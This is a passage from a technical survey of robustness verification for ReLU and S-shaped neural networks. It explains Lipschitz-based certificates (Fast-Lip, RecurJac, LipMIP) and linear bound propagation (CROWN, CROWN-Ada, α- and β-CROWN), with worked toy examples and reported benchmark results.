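Fast-Lin puts a floor under the margin itself. Fast-Lip, the other algorithm in the 2018 paper, puts a ceiling on the margin's slope and divides the margin at x0 by it. If K is the ceiling for the ball of radius ε, Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee gives a certified radius of

min( g(x0)/K, ε )

For a ReLU network, any upper limit on the q-norm of the gradient over the ball can serve as K. CLEVER only estimates the largest norm from samples, while Fast-Lip proves an upper limit on it. Overestimating K makes the radius smaller but still valid, whereas underestimating it can give a radius that contains adversarial examples. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, measured both errors on networks small enough to solve exactly. On networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from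 7s, CLEVER's estimate was on average 37% too low, which inflates g(x0)/K by 59%. Fast-Lip's K was 63% too high, which shrinks the ratio by 39%.

### The gradient as a product of matrices

Within each on/off pattern the network is linear, and its gradient is

∇g(x) = W(m)·Λ(m−1)·W(m−1) ⋯ Λ(1)·W(1),

where W(m) is the margin row and Λ(k) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer k that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The input affects the gradient only through these on/off matrices. The exact constant is the largest norm of the product over all on/off patterns that occur in the ball.

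Finding the largest l-1 norm of the gradient can be hard even with one hidden layer. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) notes that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang showed this is equivalent, for such a network, to Max-Cut, the NP-complete problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. For their certificate, Raghunathan et al. relaxed the problem to a semidefinite program. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats Fast-Lip as the counterpart of that method for networks with more layers.

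Weng and colleagues avoid the hard problem by bounding each component of the gradient separately and letting each undecided neuron be on or off independently of the others. Fast-Lin's pre-activation bounds at radius ε determine which neurons are always on, always off, or undecided.

### One hidden layer

Let w be the margin row. A hidden neuron r that is on adds w_r·W(1)_r,k to the k-th component of the gradient, and a neuron that is off adds nothing. The always-on neurons therefore contribute a fixed amount, C_k. The undecided neurons contribute something between two limits:

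L_k = the sum of the negative products w_r·W(1)_r,k over undecided neurons

U_k = the sum of the positive ones.

The component lies between C_k + L_k and C_k + U_k, so its absolute value is at most

M_k = max( |C_k + L_k|, |C_k + U_k| ).

Fast-Lip takes K = ‖M‖q, the dual norm of the vector of these limits.

In network A, g = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1. The first neuron adds (1, 1) to the gradient when it is on, and the second adds (−1, 1). Once ε passes 0.5 in the l-infinity norm, both are undecided. Then C = (0, 0), L = (−1, 0), U = (1, 2) and M = (1, 2), so K = 3. At smaller radii the first neuron is always on, which gives C = (1, 1), L = (−1, 0) and U = (0, 1), but M is still (1, 2). The margin at x0 is 2, so any ε of at least 2/3 yields a certified radius of 2/3, slightly less than the 0.683 certified by Fast-Lin.

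The true constant is 2, which would give the exact radius, 1. Fast-Lip's K is larger because it adds the largest size of each component, 1 + 2, even though no input reaches both. The first component has size 1 only when exactly one neuron is on, and the second has size 2 only when both are on.

Weng and colleagues also give a simpler bound: the norm of the always-on part plus the norm of each undecided neuron's whole contribution. On network A, this bound is 2 + 2 = 4, which gives a radius of 0.5. It counts every undecided neuron as on, even where two contributions have opposite signs. For a network with one hidden layer, it is at least ‖M‖q by the triangle inequality.

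### Why the l-1 norm is the favourable case

Bounding the components separately relies on the inequality

max over x of ‖∇g(x)‖q ≤ ‖(max over x of |∂g/∂x_1|, max over x of |∂g/∂x_2|, …)‖q.

On the left, one input must serve all components. On the right, each component has its own worst input. For an l-1 ball the dual norm is the largest absolute component, and the inequality becomes an equality, because the order of two maxima does not matter:

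max over x of (max over k of |∂g/∂x_k|) = max over k of (max over x of |∂g/∂x_k|).

The only remaining looseness is in the bound on each component, and on network A that bound is exact. The largest component is 2, and some inputs near x0 turn both neurons on, so K = 2 is exact and Fast-Lip certifies the exact radius. For the l-2 ball, K is √5, the length of (1, 2).

| Norm of the change | Norm product | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Exact r0 |
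|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| l-2 | 1 | 0.894 | 0.878 | 1 |
| l-infinity | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.683 | 1 |

Weng and colleagues also found that Fast-Lip certified larger l-1 radii than Fast-Lin on trained two-layer networks, though usually not on deeper ones. The norm product gives an unusually tight bound on network A in the l-2 norm because the columns of its first weight matrix are perpendicular.

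### More layers

For a deeper network the same step repeats. Let Y(k) be the matrix of derivatives of the numbers entering layer k + 1 with respect to the inputs. It starts as Y(0) = W(1) and continues as

Y(k) = W(k+1)·Λ(k)·Y(k−1).

Fast-Lip stores three matrices for each Y: a fixed part C, and the lowest and highest values, L and U, of the rest. At the start C = W(1), and L and U are zero. To find entry (j, n) of the next Y, it adds up the contributions of the neurons i in layer k, each with weight w = W(k+1)_j,i:

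- An always-on neuron adds w·C_i,n to the new C. It adds w·U_i,n to the new U if w is positive and w·L_i,n if w is negative, and the other way round for the new L.
- An undecided neuron adds nothing to the new C. Its contribution is either 0 or w times a number between C_i,n + L_i,n and C_i,n + U_i,n, so the new U receives the largest value this can take, or 0 if that is larger. The new L receives the smallest value, or 0 if that is smaller.
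- An always-off neuron adds nothing.

After the margin row, each component of the gradient lies between C + L and C + U. The last step is the same as for one hidden layer.

The choice of ε still matters, because a larger ball usually leaves more neurons undecided and raises K, while a smaller ball may cap the radius at ε. Weng and colleagues mention a binary search for the best value. But unlike Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip doesn't have to verify the whole ε-ball to certify a radius. Whenever the margin at x0 is positive and K is finite, min(g(x0)/K, ε) is a valid positive radius. At ε = 1 on network A, Fast-Lin's lower bound on the margin is −0.75, so it certifies nothing, while Fast-Lip still returns 2/3.

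### The cheaper order

The recursion above starts at the input, so every intermediate matrix has one column per input, or 784 for an MNIST image. Fast-Lip can also start at the output, bounding W(m)·Λ(m−1)·W(m−1) first. Each intermediate result is then a single row for one margin, or ten rows for ten class scores. For one margin, a step between two layers of 1,024 neurons takes about a million multiplications when the recursion starts at the output, and 784 times as many when it starts at the input.

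The product of several exact matrices is the same whether you multiply from the left or from the right, but with ranges as entries the two results may differ. The two-hidden-layer network used to compare Fast-Lin with intervals is an example. It has s = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2), with y1 = h1 − h2 − 0.5 and y2 = h2 − h1 + 1, where h1 and h2 are network A's hidden outputs. At ε = 0.5, the only decided neuron is the first one in the first layer, which is always on.

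If we start at the input, the derivatives of y1 lie in [0, 1] and [1, 2], and those of y2 lie in [−1, 0] and [−2, −1]. Combining them gives M = (1, 2) and K = 3. If we start at the output, the weights on h1 and h2 both lie in [−1, 1], which gives M = (2, 2) and K = 4. The true Lipschitz constant is 2, and the product of norms gives a bound of 8.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off in RecurJac, their successor to Fast-Lip. The version that starts at the input usually gave slightly tighter bounds. But on a ten-layer network for CIFAR, a dataset of small colour photographs, it took at least an hour to compute one Lipschitz constant, while the version that starts at the output took 10.5 seconds.

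### Why the bound decays with depth

Pre-activation bounds generally widen from layer to layer, so later layers have more undecided neurons. Weng and colleagues say the last few layers in particular make Fast-Lip too conservative in deep networks.

An undecided neuron can also loosen Fast-Lip's bound more than Fast-Lin's. At ε = 0.625 the first neuron of network A receives inputs between −0.25 and 2.25, so it is off only in a small corner of the ball. Fast-Lin bounds its output between two lines of slope 0.9, and the gap between them shrinks to zero as the lower input limit approaches zero. Fast-Lip allows any slope from 0 to 1, however small the region where the neuron is off.

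The ranges then compound from layer to layer. If an entry of Y can lie anywhere between -a and a and feeds an undecided neuron, its contribution to the next layer through a weight w can lie anywhere between -|w|·a and |w|·a. Once most entries are like this, the recursion is close to multiplying matrices of absolute weights, and positive and negative weights no longer cancel. For l-1 and l-infinity balls, this cannot make Fast-Lip worse than the norm product, because taking absolute values does not change those operator norms. For l-2 balls it can, because taking absolute values can increase the l-2 norm. Network A's first weight matrix, for example, has an l-2 norm of 1.41, which rises to 2 when its entries are replaced by their absolute values.

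On Weng and colleagues' 4 × [1024] MNIST network, the average l-2 radius is 0.065 for Fast-Lip and 0.177 for the norm product, although they write that Fast-Lip outperforms the norm product. In the l-infinity norm, Fast-Lip's radius is larger than the norm product's, but it falls from 81% of Fast-Lin's radius with two layers to 32% with four.

Some of the looseness would remain even if K were exact, because a Lipschitz constant measures how fast the margin can change, not whether it rises or falls. In the example above, y1 + y2 is always 0.5, so s never drops below 0.5 and every radius is safe. But s is 0.5 at x0 and its exact Lipschitz constant is 2, so the Lipschitz certificate stops at 0.25. Fast-Lin certifies a radius of at least 0.5.

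### RecurJac

RecurJac keeps Fast-Lip's recursion for entries whose sign is unknown and treats the others more carefully. If an entry of Y can never be positive, it is possible to determine whether an undecided neuron that multiplies it should be on or off in the worst case. RecurJac sets the neuron to that state and merges it into the neighbouring weight matrices. This leaves a network with one fewer layer, to which the same step applies. Zhang and colleagues show that with two layers of ReLUs the formulas for each component reduce to Fast-Lip's.

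The two-hidden-layer example needs only one such step. At ε = 0.15, the first neuron in each hidden layer is always on. Let a and t be 1 or 0 according to whether the second neuron of the first and second hidden layers is on. The weights on h1 and h2 are 1 − t and t − 1, and the gradient's first component is

(1 − t) + a·(t − 1).

Fast-Lip adds the separate ranges [0, 1] and [−1, 0] to get [−1, 1]. RecurJac uses the fact that t − 1 is never positive, so the component is smallest when a = 1. The two terms then cancel to 0, so the range is [0, 1].

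For l-infinity balls, RecurJac also adds components of known sign before taking the worst case. Here both components are non-negative and sum to 2·(1 − t), which gives the exact value, K = 2, while Fast-Lip gives 3.

A further improvement uses the fact that K is smaller in smaller balls. Instead of K·R, Zhang and colleagues bound the loss of margin at distance R by the integral of K over all radii from 0 to R, which they approximate from above in 30 steps. On network A, RecurJac finds K = 2 up to radius 0.5, where both components are non-negative, and K = 3 beyond it. The margin of 2 runs out when

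2 × 0.5 + 3 × (R − 0.5) = 2,

so RecurJac certifies every radius below 0.833, more than the LP relaxation's 0.75.

The comparison of the two methods used MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. The figures are average l-infinity radii over 100 images with random target classes.

| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | ordinary | 0.0237 | 0.0287 | 21% |
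| 3 layers | adversarial | 0.1175 | 0.1375 | 17% |
| 4 layers | ordinary | 0.0188 | 0.0240 | 27% |
| 4 layers | adversarial | 0.0527 | 0.0860 | 63% |

The Fast-Lip figure for the ordinary three-layer network is about twice the one Weng and colleagues reported for a network of the same size. The networks may differ, or the integral may have helped both methods, so the gains are more informative than the absolute values. On deeper networks and small balls, RecurJac's Lipschitz constants were sometimes a hundred times smaller than Fast-Lip's. RecurJac was slower on the ten-layer CIFAR network, taking 10.5 seconds against 2.4 for Fast-Lip. It also handles activation functions other than ReLU, including sigmoid and tanh.

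### Exact local constants

Jordan and Dimakis extended mixed-integer programming from the margin to its gradient. Their algorithm, LipMIP, gives each undecided neuron a 0-or-1 variable, as Tjeng and colleagues did. It also adds constraints for the backward pass, where the same variables switch gradient entries on or off. These constraints need limits on every entry in advance, which LipMIP computes with Fast-Lip's recursion. LipMIP can stop early and still return a valid upper bound.

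They then compared other methods with the exact values in l-infinity balls. The MNIST networks had three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the ball had radius 0.1. The networks trained on synthetic data were of similar size, but their region was the whole unit hypercube.

| Method | Kind of result | Average error, MNIST | Average error, synthetic | Time, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | +28% | 20.6 s |
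| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 0 | 69 s |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | upper bound | +39% | +362% | 0.23 s |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | +388% | 0.002 s |
| LipSDP, a semidefinite program | upper bound | +114% | +39% | 20.6 s |
| Norm product | upper bound | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 s |

Fast-Lip was much closer on the small ball, where pre-activation bounds can determine whether many neurons are active or inactive. The bounds probably determine this for few neurons over the whole hypercube, where LipSDP, which bounds the slope over all inputs, did far better.

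Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under the exponential time hypothesis (a standard assumption in complexity theory), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the Lipschitz constant for l-1 or l-infinity balls to within a factor nearly proportional to the size of the network.

An exact method must also exclude false slopes that the chain rule can produce. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but standard software returns 2 at x = 0 because it treats both neurons as off. Jordan and Dimakis proved that almost all ReLU networks are free of these false slopes. Fast-Lip can ignore them because it only needs an upper bound. In this example, it would allow both neurons to be off near zero and return K = 2, which is too high but still valid.

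### Linear bounds on the gradient

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, used the technique of Fast-Lin and CROWN to bound the gradient. The difficult term is a product J·s, where J is a derivative with unknown sign and s, between 0 and 1, is the slope of an undecided neuron. If J lies in [−1.5, 1.5], Fast-Lip and RecurJac let the product take any value in [−1.5, 1.5], whatever J is. But the product always lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0), the second of which is a ReLU of J. Shi and colleagues replace each of these curves with a straight line and substitute backwards, so the bound still depends on J. They prove that no other pair of lines is tighter.

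Their experiments use RecurJac as the baseline instead of Fast-Lip. On a three-layer MNIST network, the average constant was 1,091 for RecurJac, which took 0.22 seconds, and 688 for the new method, which took 5 seconds. Splitting undecided neurons into on and off cases for up to a minute lowered the new method's constant to 397. On a six-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the constants were 365 million for the norm product, 12.5 million for RecurJac's relaxation and 1.05 million for the new one. Even with the smallest of these, a margin of 10 certifies a change of only about 0.00001.

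### Work from 2025 and 2026

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes local l-2 constants for the whole vector of class scores, and its average certified radius was 6.14 times the one from a trivial bound. To get the radius, it divides the margin by √2 times the constant, because the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector does. Fast-Lip avoids this factor by bounding the margin's own gradient. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact constants for networks with any piecewise linear activation by repeatedly dividing the problem into cases. If it stops early, it still returns upper and lower bounds on the constant.

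Other researchers change the network to make it easier to bound. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) replaces some activation functions with linear ones, which have no on/off state to leave undecided. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of work on networks whose Lipschitz constant is known by design, whereas the constant of an ordinarily trained feed-forward network is unknown. When the constant is known in advance, a certificate takes one forward pass, with no pre-activation bounds or recursion. The difficulty is then in training the network to have margins large enough for the certificates to be useful.

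## CROWN: choosing the lower line neuron by neuron

Fast-Lin sets the slope of an undecided ReLU's lower line to u/(u − l), making it parallel to the upper line to save computation. But any line a·z with a from 0 to 1 also stays at or below the ReLU. A steeper line is closer to the ReLU for positive z and further from it for negative z, so no slope is closest across the whole interval.

There is no such choice for the upper line. Any straight line on or above the ReLU at both l and u is also on or above the chord between those two points, so the chord is the lowest upper line at every z between l and u. CROWN keeps Fast-Lin's chord and chooses the slope of the lower line separately for each neuron.

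### Two recursions instead of one

In the CROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for any activation function σ that has a line on each side of it between l and u:

α_L·(z + β_L) ≤ σ(z) ≤ α_U·(z + β_U).

The four numbers α_U, β_U, α_L and β_L may differ from neuron to neuron. The paper assumes both slopes are non-negative and notes that the theorem extends easily to negative ones. For an undecided ReLU, α_U = u/(u − l), β_U = −l, α_L = a and β_L = 0.

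To bound output j from above, the algorithm carries a row of weights, Λ, from the last layer back to the input.

1. Start with Λ(m), which has a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else.
2. Form the row Λ(k)·W(k). Its entries are the weights on the outputs of layer k − 1.
3. Multiply each non-negative entry by its neuron's upper slope and each negative entry by its neuron's lower slope. The result is Λ(k − 1). Store the offset that belongs to each chosen line, β_U or β_L, in Δ(k − 1).
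4. Repeat until Λ(0), which holds the weights on the inputs. Inputs have no activation function, so their slope is 1.

The lower bound needs a second row, Ω, with the choices exchanged: a non-negative entry takes the lower line and a negative entry the upper one. Its offsets go into Θ. The two enclosing functions are

f_U(x) = Λ(0)·x + Σ Λ(k)·(b(k) + Δ(k))

f_L(x) = Ω(0)·x + Σ Ω(k)·(b(k) + Θ(k)),

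where k runs from 1 to m, and Δ(m) and Θ(m) are zero because the last layer has no activation function. Over the ball, the dual norm gives the extremes as before. The largest value of f_U is its value at x0 plus ε‖Λ(0)‖q, and the smallest value of f_L is its value at x0 minus ε‖Ω(0)‖q.

If every neuron has equal upper and lower slopes, Λ and Ω coincide and the theorem becomes Fast-Lin's. Fast-Lin can check a weight's sign after multiplying by the slope, because its slopes for undecided neurons are always positive. CROWN's lower slope can be 0, which would erase the sign, so CROWN checks the sign before multiplying.

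The two-hidden-layer network from the comparison with intervals shows how the recursions separate. Its output is s = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2), with y1 = h1 − h2 − 0.5 and y2 = h2 − h1 + 1, and the radius is 0.5. Suppose every undecided neuron has lower slope 1. Then h2 lies between z2 and (z2 + 1)/2, and

0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 ≤ y1 ≤ 2·x2 + 0.5.

Fast-Lin's two functions for y1 were 0.5 apart at every input, while CROWN's are between 0 and 1 apart, depending on x. Both pairs give y1 the range [−1, 1.5], and y2 has the same range. At the next layer, the upper bound on s uses the chords, with Λ(2) = (0.6, 0.6), and the lower bound uses the lines of slope 1, with Ω(2) = (1, 1). In both bounds the weights on h1 and h2 cancel, because y1 + y2 is always 0.5. The upper bound on s is 1.5, as with Fast-Lin, but the lower bound rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the true minimum.

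### The smallest-area rule

The theorem accepts any slope from 0 to 1 but does not recommend one. Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. That area consists of two triangles that meet at the origin. To the right, the base is u and the line ends (1 − a)·u below the ReLU. To the left, the base is |l| and the line ends a·|l| below it. The total is

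area = ½·[(1 − a)·u² + a·l²] = ½·u² − ½·a·(u² − l²).

The area is linear in a, so it is smallest at one end of the range. If u is larger than |l|, the area shrinks as a grows, so the best slope is 1. If u is smaller than |l|, the best slope is 0. If they are equal, every slope gives the same area, and the rule sets the slope to 1. CROWN-Ada is CROWN for ReLU networks with this rule. DeepPoly, a verifier that Gagandeep Singh and colleagues developed independently and published in 2019, uses the same rule.

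The smallest possible area between the ReLU and its lower line is half the square of the smaller of u and |l|. Fast-Lin's line leaves an area of ½·u·|l|. For a neuron whose input lies between −0.25 and 2.25, Fast-Lin's line leaves 0.281, nine times the 0.031 left by CROWN's rule.

The lower bound treats a neuron with a positive weight as always on when a = 1 and always off when a = 0. In the first hidden layer, l and u are equally far from the neuron's input at x0, so u is at least |l| exactly when the neuron is on at x0 (or right at the threshold). The rule therefore keeps each of these neurons in the state it has at the original image. In later layers, l and u are usually not centered on the neuron's input at x0, so the rule can choose a different state.

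For a network with one hidden layer, CROWN's lower lines stay the same as the ball grows and the chords can only rise, so the lower bound on the margin can only fall. A binary search therefore cannot miss a larger certifiable radius, as it can with Fast-Lin.

Fast-Lin's slope minimises the largest vertical gap rather than the area. The gap is a·|l| at the left end of the interval and (1 − a)·u at the right end, and the slope u/(u − l) makes the two equal. With CROWN-Ada, the gap is zero on one side of the interval and reaches the smaller of u and |l| at the far end of the other, which is always more than Fast-Lin's largest gap. CROWN-Ada therefore has a smaller average error over the interval but a larger maximum error. Which method helps more depends on the value of z at the worst input.

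### One network where the rule wins and one where it loses

Network B differs from network A only in two constants:

z1 = x1 + x2 − 1
z2 = x1 − x2
g = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 2

With x0 = (0, 0) and the l-infinity ball again, the first ReLU is never negative and z2 is at most 2ε, so the margin is at least 2 − 2ε. The margin is exactly 0 at (1, −1), so r0 = 1, the same as for network A.

For ε above 0.5, the first neuron is undecided and z1 lies in [−1 − 2ε, −1 + 2ε]. The negative side is longer, so CROWN-Ada sets a = 0 and the neuron disappears from the lower bound. The second neuron has weight −1 and takes its chord, (z2 + 2ε)/2. This gives

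g ≥ 2 − ε − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 2 − 2ε.

CROWN-Ada therefore certifies every radius below 1, the exact value. Fast-Lin gives the first neuron a lower line of slope (2ε − 1)/(4ε). Fast-Lin's bound is then 1.5 + 1/(4ε) − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = (3 + √17)/8, or about 0.890.

On network A the first neuron's input is centred on 1 instead of −1. The rule sets a = 1, the bound is 2 − 3ε, and CROWN-Ada certifies every radius below 0.667. Fast-Lin certified 0.683 on the same network. To see what other slopes would do, leave a open. The lower bound on the margin is then

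g ≥ (a − 0.5)·x1 + (a + 0.5)·x2 + 1 + a − ε,

and the same calculation for network B gives the last column of this table.

| Lower slope of the first neuron | Radius on network A | Radius on network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fast-Lin's u/(u − l) | 0.683 | 0.890 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Chosen by the rule | 0.667 | 1 |

A slope of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.75 on network A. The linear program over the triangles gives the same radius, so no relaxation that treats the neurons one at a time can do better there. Yet the line is poor by the area measure that CROWN's rule uses. At ε = 0.625 it leaves an area of 1.281, about forty times the 0.031 left by the line of slope 1, but it gives a better lower bound on the margin, 0.25 instead of 0.125.

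This happens because the worst input depends on a. When a is above 0.5, both coefficients in the lower bound are positive, and the bound is smallest at (−ε, −ε). There z1 = 1 − 2ε, which is negative, so a steeper line lowers the bound. When a is below 0.5, the coefficient of x1 is negative and the worst input moves to (ε, −ε), where z1 = 1 and a steeper line raises the bound. The bound is therefore highest at a = 0.5. The interval for z1 is mostly positive, but at the slope the rule recommends, the worst input makes z1 negative.

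The best slope also depends on the norm. For l-2 changes to network A, it is 2/3, which certifies a radius of 0.884, compared with 0.878 for Fast-Lin and 0.874 for CROWN-Ada.

A bad choice can cost far more than this. Recall the one-input network on which Fast-Lin certified 0.5 and 1.2 but not 0.8, with margin

g = ReLU(x + 0.4) + 2·ReLU(−x − 0.5) + 0.15.

At x0 = 0 the first neuron is on and the second is off, so CROWN-Ada uses slopes 1 and 0. Its bound is 0.55 − ε, so it certifies no radius beyond 0.55. Using slope 0 for both neurons whenever they are undecided changes only the first slope, but the bound then stays at or above 0.15 for every radius, which proves that every radius is safe.

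These networks have one or two inputs and two hidden neurons, and a single slope determines the result. On trained networks with thousands of neurons, Zhang and colleagues report that the rule gives radii 8 to 28% larger than Fast-Lin's. Still, choosing the smallest area for each neuron is a heuristic. It ignores the other neurons and the output, so it cannot guarantee the best bound, or even one better than Fast-Lin's.

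### Searching for better slopes

The obvious remedy is to choose the slopes by their effect on the output, which is easy to compute for a network with one hidden layer. If neuron r has weight w_r > 0 in the margin, raising its lower slope changes the lower bound at the rate w_r·z_r, where z_r is the neuron's input at the point where the linear bound is smallest.

Neither Fast-Lin nor CROWN-Ada certifies network A at ε = 0.7. At a = 1 the bound is −0.1 and the worst input has z1 = −0.4. A gradient step of size 1 lowers the slope a to 0.6 and raises the bound to 0.06, which certifies the network at this radius. A second step of the same size would overshoot to a = 0.2, where the bound is −0.2. This does no harm because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can keep the best bound it has found and stop at any time.

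Lyu and colleagues built Fastened CROWN on this idea. Their result that CROWN's formula solves the linear program for a fixed set of lines assumes that all neurons use the same lines for earlier layers. Fastened CROWN drops that assumption. For each neuron in a later layer, it searches for the earlier slopes that give that neuron the highest lower limit, and separately for those that give the lowest upper limit. With more than two layers, the search is generally not convex, so gradient steps may not reach the best slopes.

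The comparison included a linear-programming method that can use both lower sides of the triangle. The figures below are average l-infinity radii for ReLU networks, and the times are per image on one processor. The last row uses a dataset of electric motor readings.

| Network | CROWN's radius | Gain from Fastened CROWN | Time | Gain from linear programming | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × [20] | 0.0261 | 6.5% | 1.3 s | 9.9% | 12 s |
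| MNIST, 5 × [100] | 0.0261 | 5.9% | 10 s | 6.6% | 446 s |
| MNIST, 20 × [20] | 0.0183 | 30.8% | 43 s | 33.8% | 199 s |
| Motor diagnosis, 12 × [20] | 0.1996 | 25.1% | 4.4 s | 37.3% | 9.5 s |

The gains were larger on the deep networks, where CROWN's fixed slopes can be poor choices in more layers. On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, linear programming was too slow, and Lyu and colleagues saved time by optimising the slopes for groups of neurons instead of for each neuron. The l-infinity radii grew by 4.1%, 1.0% and 8.8% for four, six and eight layers. In the l-2 norm, the six-layer network's average radius was 0.6% smaller than CROWN's.

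### Optimising the slopes and the inner bounds together

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced the version now called α-CROWN. It treats the lower slopes of all undecided neurons as one long list of variables, α, and looks for

the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of the smallest value of f_L(x) in the ball.

The dual norm gives the exact solution to the inner problem, so only α needs a search. Each step runs the backward recursion, computes the gradient with the same software used to train neural networks, updates the slopes, and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. The search runs on a GPU, and Xu and colleagues found it ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

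If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, the best result α-CROWN can reach equals the linear program's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved this for l-infinity balls in *Beta-CROWN*. In network A, for example, the best slope and the linear program both give 0.75. But α-CROWN can also tighten the bounds. The limits l and u of a neuron in a later layer come from CROWN, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers, and searching over those slopes can tighten the limits and shrink the triangles. A linear program cannot do this, because treating l and u as variables would make its constraints non-linear.

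The choice of a matters for the second-layer neuron that receives only h2, which Fast-Lin treats as undecided. The interval for z2 is [−2ε, 2ε], which extends equally far on both sides of 0, so the rule sets a = 1 and the second-layer neuron's lower limit is −2ε. A linear program with that limit lets the neuron output ε when its input is 0. With a = 0, the lower limit is 0, so the neuron is always on and its relaxation is exact.

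Xu and colleagues plotted this effect on a larger network. They built a linear program from the limits given by a simple slope heuristic. Its bound was much tighter than the heuristic's, but after some gradient steps α-CROWN's bound was tighter still. A new linear program built from the optimised limits gave a slightly tighter bound again, so the gradient steps had not quite reached the optimum.

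They used α-CROWN inside a branch-and-bound verifier, which splits undecided neurons into on and off cases until every case has a positive lower bound. Their baseline, BaBSR, computes its bounds by solving linear programs. The test problems came from CIFAR-10 networks with between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs. These are average times in seconds for three of the five problem sets.

| Method | Base network, easy | Base network, hard | Deep network |
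|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 522 | 2,875 | 2,855 |
| Unoptimised slopes, many splits in parallel | 587 | 3,014 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, one split at a time | 94 | 1,384 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes, many splits in parallel | 12 | 634 | 82 |

With unoptimised slopes, the parallel verifier was slightly slower than the baseline because its bounds were too loose to discard many cases. Optimising the slopes made verification two to ten times faster, even without parallel splitting.

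The number of slopes can become a problem. Ideally, every hidden neuron would have its own slopes for all undecided neurons before it, one set for its lower limit and one for its upper limit. In a 4 × [1024] network with every neuron undecided, that would be about 6.3 million slopes. Wang and colleagues let all neurons in a layer share their slopes, which would leave about 9,000. Sharing may loosen the bounds but cannot make them invalid.

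Optimising the slopes alone does not make branch and bound complete, though. Xu and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on the interval from −1 to 1, with each ReLU treated as a separate neuron. The function is always 0. Splitting both neurons gives four cases, including one where the first neuron is off and the second is on. This is possible only at x = 0, but backward substitution ignores the split conditions and minimises −x over the whole interval, which gives −1. Xu and colleagues used a linear program to rule out such cases. Beta-CROWN instead adds each split condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the example, the condition x ≤ 0 adds β·x, and β = 1 raises the bound from −1 to 0. Beta-CROWN optimises α and β together.

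With this addition, the gap between fixed slopes and full optimisation could be very large. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, CROWN with fixed slopes verified 1% of test images at an l-infinity radius of 0.3, taking 0.1 seconds per image. Beta-CROWN with branch and bound verified 70.5%, taking 21 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no method could verify more than 76.5%. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, with a radius of 2/255, CROWN verified 35.5% and Beta-CROWN 44%, with an upper limit of 50%. These gains come from better slopes, split conditions and many splits together, so they do not measure the effect of better slopes alone.

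### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) lists it as the winner of every international verification competition from 2021 to 2025. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

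*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by several of the verifier's developers, describes the usual order of work for control problems. The verifier first attacks the network, since a counterexample settles the question. If the attack fails, it runs bound propagation once without splitting. Only if that is inconclusive does it start branch and bound, which can process tens of thousands of smaller regions at the same time. In control problems it usually splits the input region instead of the neurons, because these problems tend to have few inputs.

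Most recent descriptions treat the slope as a parameter to optimise. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the search over a family of lower bounds α-CROWN's key innovation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the lower and upper output bounds separate slopes, since the best slope for one may not suit the other. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) treats the 0-or-1 rule as the special case with no optimisation steps. Each added step requires a full backward pass.

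The fixed rule is still useful where simplicity matters more than a slightly tighter bound. *Certified but Private* (2026) uses it in zero-knowledge proofs, which let a network's owner prove that a CROWN bound is correct without revealing the weights. The proof must show that every lower slope a is valid. If a is 0 or 1, proving that a·(a − 1) = 0 is enough, whereas a slope anywhere between them requires a lookup argument. For a 4 × [1024] ReLU network, computing the CROWN bound took 0.44 seconds, producing the proof took 226 seconds, and checking it took under 10 seconds.

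## CROWN for sigmoid, tanh and arctan, and with quadratic bounds

CROWN's theorem needs only one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound on an activation function, and Zhang and colleagues give rules for choosing these lines for sigmoid, tanh and arctan. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1, tanh from −1 to 1, and arctan from −π/2 to π/2. All three are S-shaped curves that are convex for negative z, concave for positive z, and steepest at zero.

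Unlike a ReLU, an S-shaped curve has no straight part, so every neuron needs two lines and adds some error.

### Where the lines go

A concave curve lies below each of its tangents and above the chord that joins its ends. For a convex curve the reverse is true. This settles two of the three cases:

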